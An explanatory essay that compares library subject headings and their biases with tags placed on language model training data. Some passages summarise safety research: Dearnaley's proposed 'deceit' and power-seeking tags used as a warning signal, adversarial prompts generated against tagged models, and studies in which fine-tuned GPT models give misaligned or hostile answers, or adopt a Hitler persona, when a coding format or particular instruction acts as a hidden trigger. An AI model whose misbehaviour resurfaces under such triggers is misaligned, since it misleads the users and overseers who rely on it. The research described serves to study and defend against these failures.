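# Fixed tag vocabularies for AI training data: whose categories they carry and who should revise them

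## Library subject headings and tagged training data

A tag vocabulary is a fixed list of labels for documents, with rules for applying them. Libraries have kept such lists for more than a century so that readers can find books by subject. Some developers of language models now put similar labels in front of the documents they train on. The model learns what kind of text tends to follow each label, so a user can later choose a label to steer what the model writes.

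Library subject headings and training data tags both need people to maintain them. Someone has to decide which labels exist, what each one covers, and when the list should change. A labeller, either a person or a classifier model, decides which labels each document gets. A missing or badly drawn category makes library books harder to find, but it affects a language model more deeply, because the model learns the categories and the gaps between them while it is learning to write. This raises the question of whose view of the world the list reflects and who should be able to revise it.

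### Subject headings, classifications and user tags

Librarians call a list of this kind a controlled vocabulary. It has one approved term for each concept, with cross-references from other terms for the same concept. The best-known example is the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), which the US national library has built up since 1898 and which libraries in many countries use. Each approved term is a subject heading, and cataloguers assign headings to a work to show what it is about.

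*Basic Subject Cataloging Using LCSH* (2011), a training manual from two American cataloguing bodies, ALCTS and the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, uses the entry "Letters" as a worked example. "Letters" is the preferred term, so the entry for "Correspondence" directs readers to "Letters", which in turn lists "Correspondence" as a "used for" reference. The entry also names two broader terms, "Biographical sources" and "Literature", and each of those lists "Letters" as a narrower term. Even this ordinary entry reflects a choice to treat letters as literature and as evidence about people's lives. Another committee might have filed them under communication or commerce.

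Librarianship Studies' *Library of Congress Subject Headings* (2017) reports that the list's fortieth edition has 342,947 records and that about 5,000 headings are added each year. It also counts 362,646 references from unapproved terms to approved ones, which is more than the number of records.

A new heading needs what cataloguers call literary warrant, meaning that published works must use the term or treat the subject. The Library of Congress record for *Lincoln Town Car automobile* (1998), for example, cites a workshop manual, the library's own database, Yahoo and a motoring dictionary. Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity*, describe warrant as one of the primary requirements for librarians outside the Library of Congress who propose headings. Proposers may also cite the words that people familiar with a topic use, including in blog posts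 and social media threads, but the Library of Congress makes the final decision. The rule keeps cataloguers from inventing subjects and ties the list to what publishers print and libraries acquire.

Unlike subject headings, the Dewey Decimal Classification gives each book a single number, which fixes its place on the shelves. A cataloguer who hesitates between two subjects can assign both headings but has to pick one number, because a book can stand in only one place. The Open Library record for *Library of Congress subject headings*, a 2005 guide to LCSH, shows the number 025.49. The digits narrow from general works and information (0) through librarianship (02) and library operations (025) to subject analysis (025.4).

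A folksonomy has no approved list of tags. Users attach whatever tags they like, and the vocabulary is everything they have typed. LibraryThing's *Tag deception* lists books that members of the cataloguing site have tagged with that word. They include the thriller *Gone Girl*, Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*, a history of a wartime ruse, the guide *How to Lie with Maps*, and *Spy the Lie*, in which former CIA officers teach readers to detect deception. Nobody told these members whether the tag means a plot that depends on deceit, a study of deceit or a defence against it.

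### Filtering text and conditioning on a tag

Developers give a language model most of its knowledge in a long first stage called pretraining. The model goes through a vast quantity of text and learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model estimates

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which grows when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the model produces one token at a time from the same predictions.

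In conditional training, the developer puts a tag c in front of the document, so that every prediction can depend on it:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Suppose documents with the tag "review" often contain star ratings. The model lowers its loss by assigning them a higher probability after that tag. This requires no definition of "review", and usually nobody supplies one. The tag's meaning for the model depends on what the documents that carry it have in common. A user can then pin the tag, which means supplying or forbidding it when the model is writing.

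Filtering also relies on labels, but the developer uses them only to decide which documents to train on, and the model never sees them. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, for toxicity and removed those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Removing whole documents also removed the non-toxic text in them, however valuable.

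Conditioning keeps those documents and tags them, so the model can learn from an abusive forum thread while also learning to associate it with a tag. A filter that wrongly flags a document removes only that document from training, but if a labeller wrongly tags many documents of one sort, conditional training teaches the model to associate that sort of writing with the tag. The association then reappears whenever someone sets that tag when generating text.

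### Tagged training from 2019 to 2026

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research built an early large example of tagged training data. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 140 gigabytes of text, and began every training sequence with a "control code" for the domain the text came from. In their samples, the opening words "A knife" lead to a scene with screams and a spider when they follow the code for horror, and to a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0 when they follow the code for reviews.

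CTRL's developers took most of its codes from the existing sources of its training data, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews and 45 of Reddit's topic forums. These domain codes divide the text into sets that do not overlap, so they work more like Dewey numbers than subject headings. Taking codes from sources takes little work, but a code's name can suggest a much broader range of text than the code covers. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces CTRL's "Opinion" code to a single forum, r/changemyviews, and its "Thought" code to another, r/showerthoughts. A user who asks CTRL for an opinion therefore gets text in the style of r/changemyviews posts.

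CTRL's list of around 50 codes also had gaps. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) sought to compare its own steering method with CTRL on seven topics, but two of them, military and space, matched none of CTRL's codes. CTRL's encyclopedia and news text must have covered both, but users had no code for requesting them. Whoever maintains a fixed list must file such material under the nearest tag, leave it untagged, or add a residual category, such as "other", for whatever fits no named tag.

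Keskar and colleagues partly got round the problem by using each document's address as its code for some of their web text, which let users make up addresses of their own. In their samples, an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced text about Bush and Blair when it was dated 2007, and Trump and May when it was dated 2018. The team also ran the model in reverse, ranking the codes most likely to have produced a given sentence. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the top three were forums on legal advice, personal finance and frugality. For a sentence against women voting, the first was r/christianity and the second r/atheism. These rankings show that a code can absorb a lot that its name does not mention, but Keskar and colleagues warn that they reflect correlations in the training data and should not support judgements about what is true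 or right.

In 2023, Google's developers reported that they had dealt with toxicity in PaLM 2, then a leading model, partly through "control tokens". *Dolma* (2024), the documentation for an open training corpus, notes that the PaLM 2 report does not explain the method in enough detail. In May 2023, Rallio, writing for the open-data group LAION in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, proposed putting descriptive tags and a short synopsis before every training example, partly for the sake of transparency. LAION released an automatic labeller that takes in about 2,000 words of a document and writes its tags, and asked people to check the labels on texts they knew well. It also released models, but these were existing models trained further on tagged examples, about two million in one case, so they did not test tagging from the start of pretraining.

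By 2026 the practice had reached a large general-purpose model. The StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example begins with a line of readable metadata giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the metadata and the document. After that, the team kept the metadata in the input but excluded it from the loss, so the model was trained to predict only the document.

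After this change, the model can still use the tag in every prediction about the document, but it is no longer trained to produce the tag itself. The team hypothesizes that by then the model has learned to use the metadata, so training can focus entirely on the text. The team's aim was more modest than CTRL's, and steering the finished model was not its stated purpose. It cites earlier research in which metadata made training more efficient, since a document's text is easier to predict when its language and type are given.

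*Step 3.5 Flash* also describes a project that used both filtering and conditioning. A classifier first sorted web pages by type of site, partly to keep shops and online tools from taking up too much of the crawl. An ensemble of six small scoring models then sorted web documents into quality tiers, and the team discarded the two lowest. A category could therefore shape the model through what the crawler collected, which documents passed the quality cut, and what the model saw in front of the text, though only the last of these left a tag for the model to learn.

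### Tags for deceit, power-seeking and anger

People seldom disagree about whether a document is in Chinese or is computer code. A more ambitious proposal would tag conduct. In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Roger Dearnaley (2023) discussed an experiment in which Tomasz Korbak and colleagues compared tagging with filtering and other methods. ("P(DOOM)" is slang for one's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Dearnaley suggested training a classifier to find sentences in which the writer deceives or recommends deceit, and enclosing them in "deceit" tags throughout the pretraining text. An operator running the model would then set the probability of the opening tag to zero. The operator could also monitor what the probability was before it was set to zero, as a warning that the model was about to deceive.

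He proposed similar tags for power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy, and for emotions such as anger. Whether some tags were allowed would depend on the setting. For example, a novelist's assistant may write angry characters, but a customer service system must never produce the tag for anger. He also mentioned tags for political viewpoint and for a writer's estimated IQ and education. The plan depends on a result from small models and three simple behaviours carrying over to large models and much more abstract behaviours.

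"Deceit" shows how much a definition has to settle. In the National Library of Medicine's *Deception* (2025), an entry in the list that medical libraries use, the heading covers both deceiving and being deceived. "Lying", "Hoax" and "False Allegations" all lead to it, and until 1997 the subject itself sat under "Lying". Dearnaley's tag is narrower in one respect, since he leaves out text that warns against deceit. *Spy the Lie*, which LibraryThing's readers tagged "deception", would presumably not get it. Subject headings also mostly give the topic of a work, whereas his tag marks what the writer is doing in a particular sentence. The tag would therefore apply to a dishonest soap advertisement but not to an honest history of fraud, which would get the heading.

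One challenge Dearnaley lists is that developers must enumerate the categories of good, bad and worrying behaviour and then work on each separately, which assumes that human conduct divides usefully into a manageable number of categories. He doubts that the method extends fully to a superhuman system able to invent new kinds of misconduct. Even for emotions, the estimates he cites range from 6 to 90 categories, so somebody would have to choose how finely to divide them.

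He notes that revision is also slow and takes a lot of computing, because the tags enter during pretraining. He suggests testing changes through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, and saving the full revision for the next time developers retrain the model to update its knowledge. Libraries also weigh the benefit of a new heading against the work of correcting old records, but they can correct those records one at a time. A model keeps its old categories until the next training run, while the gap grows between what a tag meant when someone defined or applied it and what people now mean by it (vocabulary drift).

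## How a tag changes what a model writes

### From labelled sentences to a pinned tag

Before conditional training begins, a labeller scores each piece of text, and a program turns the score into a tag and puts it in front of that piece. After ordinary training on the tagged text, an operator can choose a tag and keep it fixed while the model writes.

The experiment behind Dearnaley's proposal for "deceit" tags used only two labels. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split documents into sentences, or computer code into lines, and scored each one automatically. They tagged it "good" if its score passed a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The tags in a polite forum post with one insult in the middle could therefore switch from "good" to "bad" and back. They found that tagging each sentence or line worked substantially better than giving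 the whole document one tag.

The threshold determines which of the two tags a sentence gets. For offensive language, the scorer estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader might leave the discussion. The team set the threshold at 0.00056, so a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic was tagged "bad", and many harmless sentences must have been too.

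Developers must also decide whether the tags count towards the loss. The *Step 3.5 Flash* team counted them only in the early part of training. Korbak and colleagues counted them throughout, so their models learned to produce tags and could have written a "bad" tag halfway through a text. To prevent this in the tests on offensive language and personal data, they started each generated text with "good" and set the probability of both tags to zero. For code, they let the model write "good" before each new line, blocked "bad", and deleted the tags afterwards.

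Dearnaley's plan is to use the probability of the "deceit" tag as a warning. This requires developers to keep the tags in the loss, because a model that was never trained to predict tags gives no meaningful probability for them.

### The model's guess and the operator's choice

A model trained without tags still has to infer what sort of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, who built a model with a separate input for tags, set this out for a corpus drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. If f stands for the source, then

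p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

where Σ_f means adding up the results for every possible f. The first factor is the probability of the token if the text comes from source f. The second is the probability that it does come from f, judging by the context so far. An ordinary model does not have to calculate the two factors separately, but if it predicts well, its answers will match this sum.

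Suppose that 80% of a corpus comes from an encyclopedia and 20% from a forum. Suppose also that the next word is "I" 0.2% of the time in the encyclopedia and 10% of the time in the forum. With no context to go on, a well-trained model gives "I" a probability of

0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.0216

or about 2%. Now a user types a few chatty sentences that are 36 times as likely to appear in the forum as in the encyclopedia. The odds of forum to encyclopedia were 1 to 4, and they become 36 to 4, or 9 to 1. The model's guess is now 90% forum, which gives

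0.1 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.0902

so "I" is about four times as likely as before.

If the operator pins the encyclopedia tag, the guess about f no longer affects the calculation, and the probability of "I" is 0.2% whether or not the user was chatty. If the operator pins the forum tag, it is 10% in both cases. Castillo and colleagues describe the difference as one of control. Without a tag, whoever writes the context controls the guess, and a few Reddit-style sentences may be enough to make the model write like Reddit. A tag lets the operator choose f instead.

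This example keeps the figures for each source fixed, but in a real model the first factor also depends on the context. An encyclopedia tag followed by a page of forum chat hardly ever occurs in training, and the formula does not determine what a model will write after it. Pinning the tag removes one way a user's words affect the output, but they can still affect it through the first factor.

### Testing "good" and "bad" tags

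Korbak and colleagues tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted text: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses and social security numbers, and Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide. Their models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training data.

The study compared tagging with ordinary training and with four other methods. Filtering removed documents with low average scores, and the model trained on the rest several times. Unlikelihood training taught the model to give lower probability to tokens in low-scoring passages. The last two methods came from reinforcement learning and gave high-scoring passages more weight in the loss.

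The team then generated 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011, about 13 times lower, for the tagged model with "good" pinned. Filtering was the only method to score better than tagging, and only for code style. But for personal information and code, filtering reduced general ability the most, which the team estimated by comparing each model's predictions with those of much larger models.

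The tagged models kept most of their other abilities. They predicted the last word of a passage slightly more accurately than ordinary models. After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks, they came closer to the ordinary models' performance than any of the alternatives did. But they did clearly worse than the ordinary models on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and their writing was somewhat less varied.

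The timing of the tags also mattered. On personal information, a model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better). The score was 0.0018 when the team introduced tags only for the second half of training, and 0.0023 when it introduced them only for the last tenth. This suggests that if maintainers add a tag to the vocabulary late, it will steer the model less well than one used from the start.

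To test the tags against attack, the team had another model, InstructGPT, write prompts meant to draw out unwanted text. It did this over ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far. After the tenth round, the tagged models still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on offensive language and personal information, but their scores had worsened from round to round and had not levelled off. This is consistent with the formula, since an attacker who cannot change the tag can still change the context.

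The team measured the 13-fold reduction with the same tools that had assigned the tags, so the result shows how well the model learned the tools' definition of toxicity. If the tools wrongly score a dialect as rude, or miss a threat in polite language, the tags and the test share the error, and the test results won't show it.

### Whether the wording of a tag matters

A tag's name might matter less to a language model than to librarians, who argue at length about what to call a subject. The model learns from the documents that carry the tag. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a paper mainly about making training more efficient.

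The MeCo training method puts the domain name of a document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% is a "cooldown" without addresses, so that the finished model also works on plain text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model trained on the same data averaged 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo reached that score with a third less data. The researchers found gains at four model sizes and with three collections of web text, although they had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

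The team then replaced every address with a random string, so that en.wikipedia.org became something like "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average was again 56.7. The strings had no meaning, but the model could still use them to group documents from the same site. Making the groups coarser, by keeping only the end of each address, such as "org", did more harm than removing the meaning and lowered the average to 56.2.

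Grouping by content worked about as well as grouping by source. The team had another model write a two- or three-word topic for each document, such as "technology leader biography", and the average was 56.6. Writing the topics took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training the model itself, so the team regarded this as a way to study the effect, not a practical method.

This suggests that renaming a tag may achieve little on its own. A library that replaces an insulting heading with a respectful one changes what its readers see, even if the same books remain under it. But if a developer renames a tag and leaves the same documents under it, the model may learn the same association with the new name. To change what the model learns, the developer would have to change which documents get the tag.

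The experiment with random strings does not prove this for steering, however, because Gao and colleagues measured test scores without supplying any tag and did not check how well a random string steers the model's writing. Wording mattered more in their other experiments, where they made up an address to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com, and put it in front of the questions. The MeCo model's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose only from 55.7 to 55.8. A made-up address has no documents of its own, so the model must have responded to its resemblance to other addresses and words, which a random string would lack.

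Wording thus matters most when a user supplies a tag the model has never seen, which a fixed list is meant to prevent. A developer can go further and use new tokens as tags, as Korbak and colleagues did. Their models began training with no associations for the "good" and "bad" tags, and those names were only for the people running the experiment.

Those averages come from questions that followed five worked examples. Without the examples, an address could make more difference on a single test. On common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with a real trivia site's address, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues also report that the made-up address factquizmaster.com raised scores on such questions by about six points. Pinning en.wikipedia.org also made the model's writing much less toxic. But an operator who pins Wikipedia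 to get polite text also asks for its other traits, such as its tone and choice of subjects, because the tag covers all of them.

### Topic tags and training speed

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested tags that are closer to subject headings than web addresses are. Classifiers gave each document one topic from a fixed list of 24 and one format, such as "knowledge article" or "personal blog", from another list of 24, which makes 576 possible combinations. The researchers compared these tags with full web addresses and with a score for educational quality, training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

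Only the addresses made training faster. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Neither topic and format tags nor quality scores made a noticeable difference, and adding either to the addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit. The team also found no gain from MeCo over ordinary training, and suggested that differences in data, models and testing software might explain the conflict with Gao and colleagues' result.

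In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) traced the difference between kinds of tag to their level of detail. When they replaced a three-level quality score with one running from about 25 to 50, the model learned as fast as it did with web addresses. They also had a language model describe each document's topic and format in its own words rather than from a fixed list, which saved about 20 billion tokens out of 100 billion. The coarse versions of both tags again had no effect.

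These results give developers a reason to prefer very detailed or open-ended tags, which are hard for people to read through, debate and keep consistent. A list of a few dozen subjects is much easier to oversee, but on this evidence it does not make training cheaper. A developer who adopts such a list needs another reason, most likely control over the output.

### Steering with topic tags, and exaggerating them

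Topic and format tags did prove useful for control. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues gave their models the beginnings of sentences about health and history, and had GPT-4o rate the continuations out of ten for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The model trained on topic and format tags received these ratings:

| Subject of the prompts | No tag | Matching tags pinned | Matching tags amplified |
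|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| History | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |

Simply pinning the tags made little difference. The clear improvement came from amplifying them, which means calculating each prediction twice, with and without the tag, and exaggerating the difference:

p_amplified(x) ∝ p(x | no tag) · [p(x | tag) / p(x | no tag)]^γ

Here x is the next token, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The formula omits the context for brevity. With γ = 0 the tag has no effect, and with γ = 1 the formula gives ordinary pinning. The ratings in the last column used γ = 1.5.

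Training with tags helped in most of these comparisons, but not all. When the team amplified the same topic and format tags in both models, the model trained with tags was rated 7.15 on history, and an ordinary model trained without them was rated 6.04. When the tag was a quality score, the ordinary model did better on history, at 7.04 against 6.45.

In the encyclopedia and forum example, "I" had a probability of about 2% without a tag and 10% with the forum tag. Amplifying the tag at γ = 1.5 raises that probability to about 20%, if all other words count as a single alternative. This is twice as high as in the forum itself. Amplifying a tag thus exaggerates whatever sets its documents apart from other text.

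Fan and colleagues fixed the tags for fashion and beauty and for a personal blog, then asked the model to continue "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At γ = 1 the model wrote about a political motive and then about Roman clothing. At γ = 2 the reason was Caesar's taste in makeup, and at γ = 4 it was that he had worn too much jewellery. The team presents this both as a sign of how strongly the tags steer the model and as a warning about false statements. The same mechanism would presumably exaggerate any slant in which documents were given a tag. If a labeller had given a country's tag mostly to articles about its wars, amplifying the tag would make the model write about war even more than those articles do.

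### When nobody sets a tag

Many users will never choose a tag, and training with tags can make a model worse at working without them. When Gao and colleagues put addresses on all the training text, the model's average score without an address was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. The score rose to 56.4 when they mixed 10% untagged text throughout training, and to 56.7 when they saved that 10% for a cooldown at the end. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of their sentences untagged for a similar reason.

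The formula suggests that a model will have difficulty when f isn't given. It then has to infer f from the context, and a model that usually received f in training has had less training in inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using an artificial language whose rules they controlled completely.

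They generated sentences in five stages and chose one of two sets of rules at each stage, which gave 32 possible grammars. Tags revealed the choice at none of the stages, the first one, the first three or all five. In the models that trained with tags, half of the examples had them and the other half had blanks in their place. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence without tags and counted how often it finished the sentence grammatically:

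| Stages revealed by tags in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given only five tokens, the model trained without tags was right 81% of the time. The models trained with three or five tags almost always failed. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to identify from each model's internal state which grammar it was processing. After five tokens, the models with three or five tags did no better than chance. With longer prompts, they caught up with the model trained without tags, and the three-tag model surpassed it.

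Tags make the formula's first factor easier to learn, because the model can learn each kind of text separately, but they worsen its estimate of the second factor. Only long prompts contain enough clues to make up for this. The average loss on untagged text was almost identical for all four models, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed the problem.

Real text is much messier than 32 artificial grammars, and its tags are often wrong, so the effect may differ in size. Results from web text give some support for its direction. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with web addresses scored 47.8 and the ordinary model scored 46.7 when each test question came with five worked examples. Without the examples, they scored 46.9 and 46.7.

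A developer could avoid the problem by setting a default tag for users who do not choose one. Somebody would have to pick the default, and most people's experience of the model would depend on that choice.

### What the model keeps under an unwanted tag

Always supplying the "good" tag does not remove what the model learned under "bad". To reduce its loss, the model that Korbak and colleagues trained on offensive text had to learn to predict insults after a "bad" tag. Anyone who can supply that tag can ask for insults, and if the developer releases the model for download, anyone with a copy can do so.

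An unwanted behaviour may also come back when nobody supplies its tag, though the evidence comes from research on fine-tuning, not on tags added during pretraining. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether common remedies remove this behaviour or only hide it, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that had already finished their main training.

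One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. The team fine-tuned the models on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, then asked them general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The team then repeated the questions but told the models to answer in a Python template, which resembled the coding examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

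Nobody had tagged the insecure code, but its format affected the model as a tag would. The subject of a text could have the same effect. In another experiment, the team mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

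Further training on good examples helped more. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding template, only 0.41% of the model's answers were still misaligned, but that was about ten times the rate without it.

The experiment closest to conditional training tested inoculation prompting, in which developers put an instruction before bad training examples to explain the bad behavior, then leave it out when the model is in use. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well without any instruction, but it gave misaligned answers under quite different instructions, including "You are a direct, honest assistant", which had no such effect on the original model.

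A second case shows how far a label's influence can spread. The training data included 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, preceded by the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers then asked the models their name, using the answer format from those examples. Models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with it almost never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the instruction back. These models also called themselves Hitler at substantial rates after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When the training instruction was worded differently, only prompts very similar to it brought the behaviour back.

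These labels were ordinary words, which already had meanings for the models and overlapped with other instructions. Tags made of new tokens should have this problem less, particularly if users cannot type them. The models in these experiments also learned their labels from a few thousand examples at the end of training, whereas tags in pretraining would accompany billions of tokens. When the bad behaviour returned, there was also no "good" tag to suppress it.

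Those differences make it unsafe to apply the percentages to conditional training. The nearest evidence from pretraining is still Korbak and colleagues' ten rounds of attacks, in which the amount of unwanted text grew even though the "good" tag stayed fixed. Testers therefore need prompts that resemble the text under the unwanted tag. General questions alone would have revealed almost no problems in Dubiński and colleagues' mixed-data models.

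## Kinds of bias found in library categories, and which of them a model would learn

A tag affects a model mainly through the documents that carry it, and sometimes through its wording. Since the late 1960s, librarians have criticised their own subject lists for both their wording and the way they group documents. Developers can use these complaints to see where a tag vocabulary is likely to go wrong, though not all of them apply to models.

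The best-known critic is Sanford Berman, for years the head cataloguer of Hennepin County Library in Minnesota. In *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), he went through the Library of Congress's headings for people and proposed remedies for the ones he thought biased. In *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies* (2005), Knowlton traced what happened to the 225 headings Berman wanted to change.

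According to *Marginalization and Exclusion* (Mai, 2016), Hope Olson's book *The Power to Name* (2002) examines how cataloguers classified eleven feminist works about groups such as Black, Jewish, lesbian and working-class women. Olson, a Canadian scholar of cataloguing, looked up every Dewey number and subject heading given to the works and suggested others that would have fitted better. She concluded that their subject matter was "separated from the mainstream and then pushed aside". Eleven books chosen for their subjects can show how a system fails, but not how often. A reviewer called the book a polemic but found its account of the bias convincing.

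Olson and Rose Schlegl also sorted other critics' complaints into types. Bullard's *Typology of creator objections to subject cataloguing of their works* lists these as treating a topic as an exception, ghettoizing it, omitting it, fitting it into an unsuitable structure, and using biased terms. For a tag vocabulary, it helps to divide the complaints into four kinds, based on what a developer would have to change: a heading's wording, its place in the hierarchy, the default that has no heading of its own, and uneven detail.

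### The wording of a heading

In 1971 the Library of Congress still had the headings "Jewish question" and "Yellow peril", a phrase for a supposed threat to the West from East Asia. Berman proposed filing books on the "Yellow peril" under "East and West" or "Pan-Pacific relations", and also under "Racism". He thought many other bad terms could be reworded, but said the "Jewish question" heading "richly merits deletion" (quoted in Durusau, 2010, *Contra Berman*). The Library eventually dropped both headings.

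The Library defended its wording by pointing to its sources, though someone still had to choose those sources. When a critic asked it to replace the word "massacre" in its classification of Native American history, its principal subject cataloguer replied that the Library uses the names that authorities in the field give to events, and cited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In *LC labeling*, Joan Marshall answered with the example of Wounded Knee, where US cavalry killed Lakota people in 1890. The Library called it a massacre in its classification scheme but used the subject heading "Wounded Knee Creek, Battle of, 1890".

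Marshall also described how the heading "Mammies" came about in 1967. Colleges had begun to teach Black studies, publishers had rushed out reprints of old books, and the Library needed a heading for the oppression of Black women under slavery. She concluded that the Library must have taken the term from the outdated reprints, not from the writings of young Black women. Literary warrant thus gave weight to old language because publishers had reprinted it.

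Bullard asked authors and artists about the headings on their own works, to test the claim by some of Berman's critics that biased headings merely reflected a biased literature. In all 36 interviews about works on Indigenous subjects, they objected to something in the standard catalogue record. Some complained that the terms did not match the language of their books or their field. Bullard chose Indigenous subjects because she expected the standard system to fail there, and only about a third of the people she contacted took part, so this result does not give a general error rate. In 18 of the 36 interviews, people also objected to an alternative record, which used vocabularies designed to represent Indigenous peoples better.

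### The place of a heading in the hierarchy

A neutrally worded heading can still show bias through the headings placed near it. Olson (1998) points out in *Mapping Beyond Dewey's Boundaries* that early editions of Dewey put the status of women at 396, between etiquette and outcast races. The editors had moved it long before she wrote, but Dewey still grouped suttee, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre, with funerals and wakes. That grouping is accurate but incomplete, because it presents the practice as a funeral custom and leaves out the violence against women.

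Cross-references give subject headings neighbours too. Marshall noted that the Library's references put gay men and lesbians under "sexual deviations". Berman objected to a reference that connected "Gipsies" with "Rogues and vagabonds", and the Library later removed it. Olson tried a different remedy for Dewey in a project that linked the terms of *A Women's Thesaurus*, a feminist vocabulary, to Dewey numbers, so that readers could start from those terms while the books stayed where they were.

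### The unmarked default

Marshall found a heading for "Jews as scientists" but none for "Christians as scientists". Books about Christians who did science went under "Scientists", along with books about scientists in general. She concluded that the people who made the list pictured the typical reader as white, Christian, male and heterosexual, and gave special headings to everyone else.

The Library has since changed "Women as accountants" to "Women accountants", but Park and Tosaka note in *Marking Gender* (2026) that there is still no heading for male accountants. They collected the headings for groups of people that contain "women", "female", "men" or "male" from the Library's November 2023 data. *Behind the LRTS Curtain* (Fernandez and Scott, 2026) reports that 2,142 of these headings, or 91.4%, were for women or girls, which leaves about 200 for men and boys.

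Literary warrant does not seem to fully explain the difference, at least for jobs. Books may mention "women scientists" more often than "male scientists", but the Library's list seems to exaggerate that habit. Warburton, Kemp and Frermann, in *Scientists & Women Scientists* (2025), compared the headings with Wikipedia's categories and with phrases from millions of books. They sorted gendered terms into those that existed only for women, only for men, or for both. The Library's list had a larger share of women-only terms than Wikipedia or the books. Under a stricter comparison, the gap between the list and the books remained for jobs but was no longer statistically significant for nationalities and ethnic groups.

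Library headings sometimes treat women as the default. Drabinski's *Representing Normal* gives the example of "Male nurses", which leaves "Nurses" to mean women. Warburton and colleagues found that people's impressions of a job's gender balance predicted the headings somewhat better than the actual balance did.

Drabinski also sees a problem with the usual remedy of adding headings for groups that have none. When the Library added "Gender non-conforming", books on that subject became easier to find, but there is no heading for "Gender conforming". Each such addition leaves the norm unnamed, which makes it harder to look up and study.

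### Uneven detail

A list can also divide some subjects finely and others hardly at all. In Berman's time, "Intelligence levels" had subdivisions for just five peoples: Chinese, Javanese, Jews, Black people (as "Negroes") and Shilluks, who live in what is now South Sudan. Berman, quoted by Tignor in *Critical Cataloging*, thought this implied that these peoples must be unusually intelligent or unusually unintelligent. He suggested adding many more peoples or dividing the subject by place.

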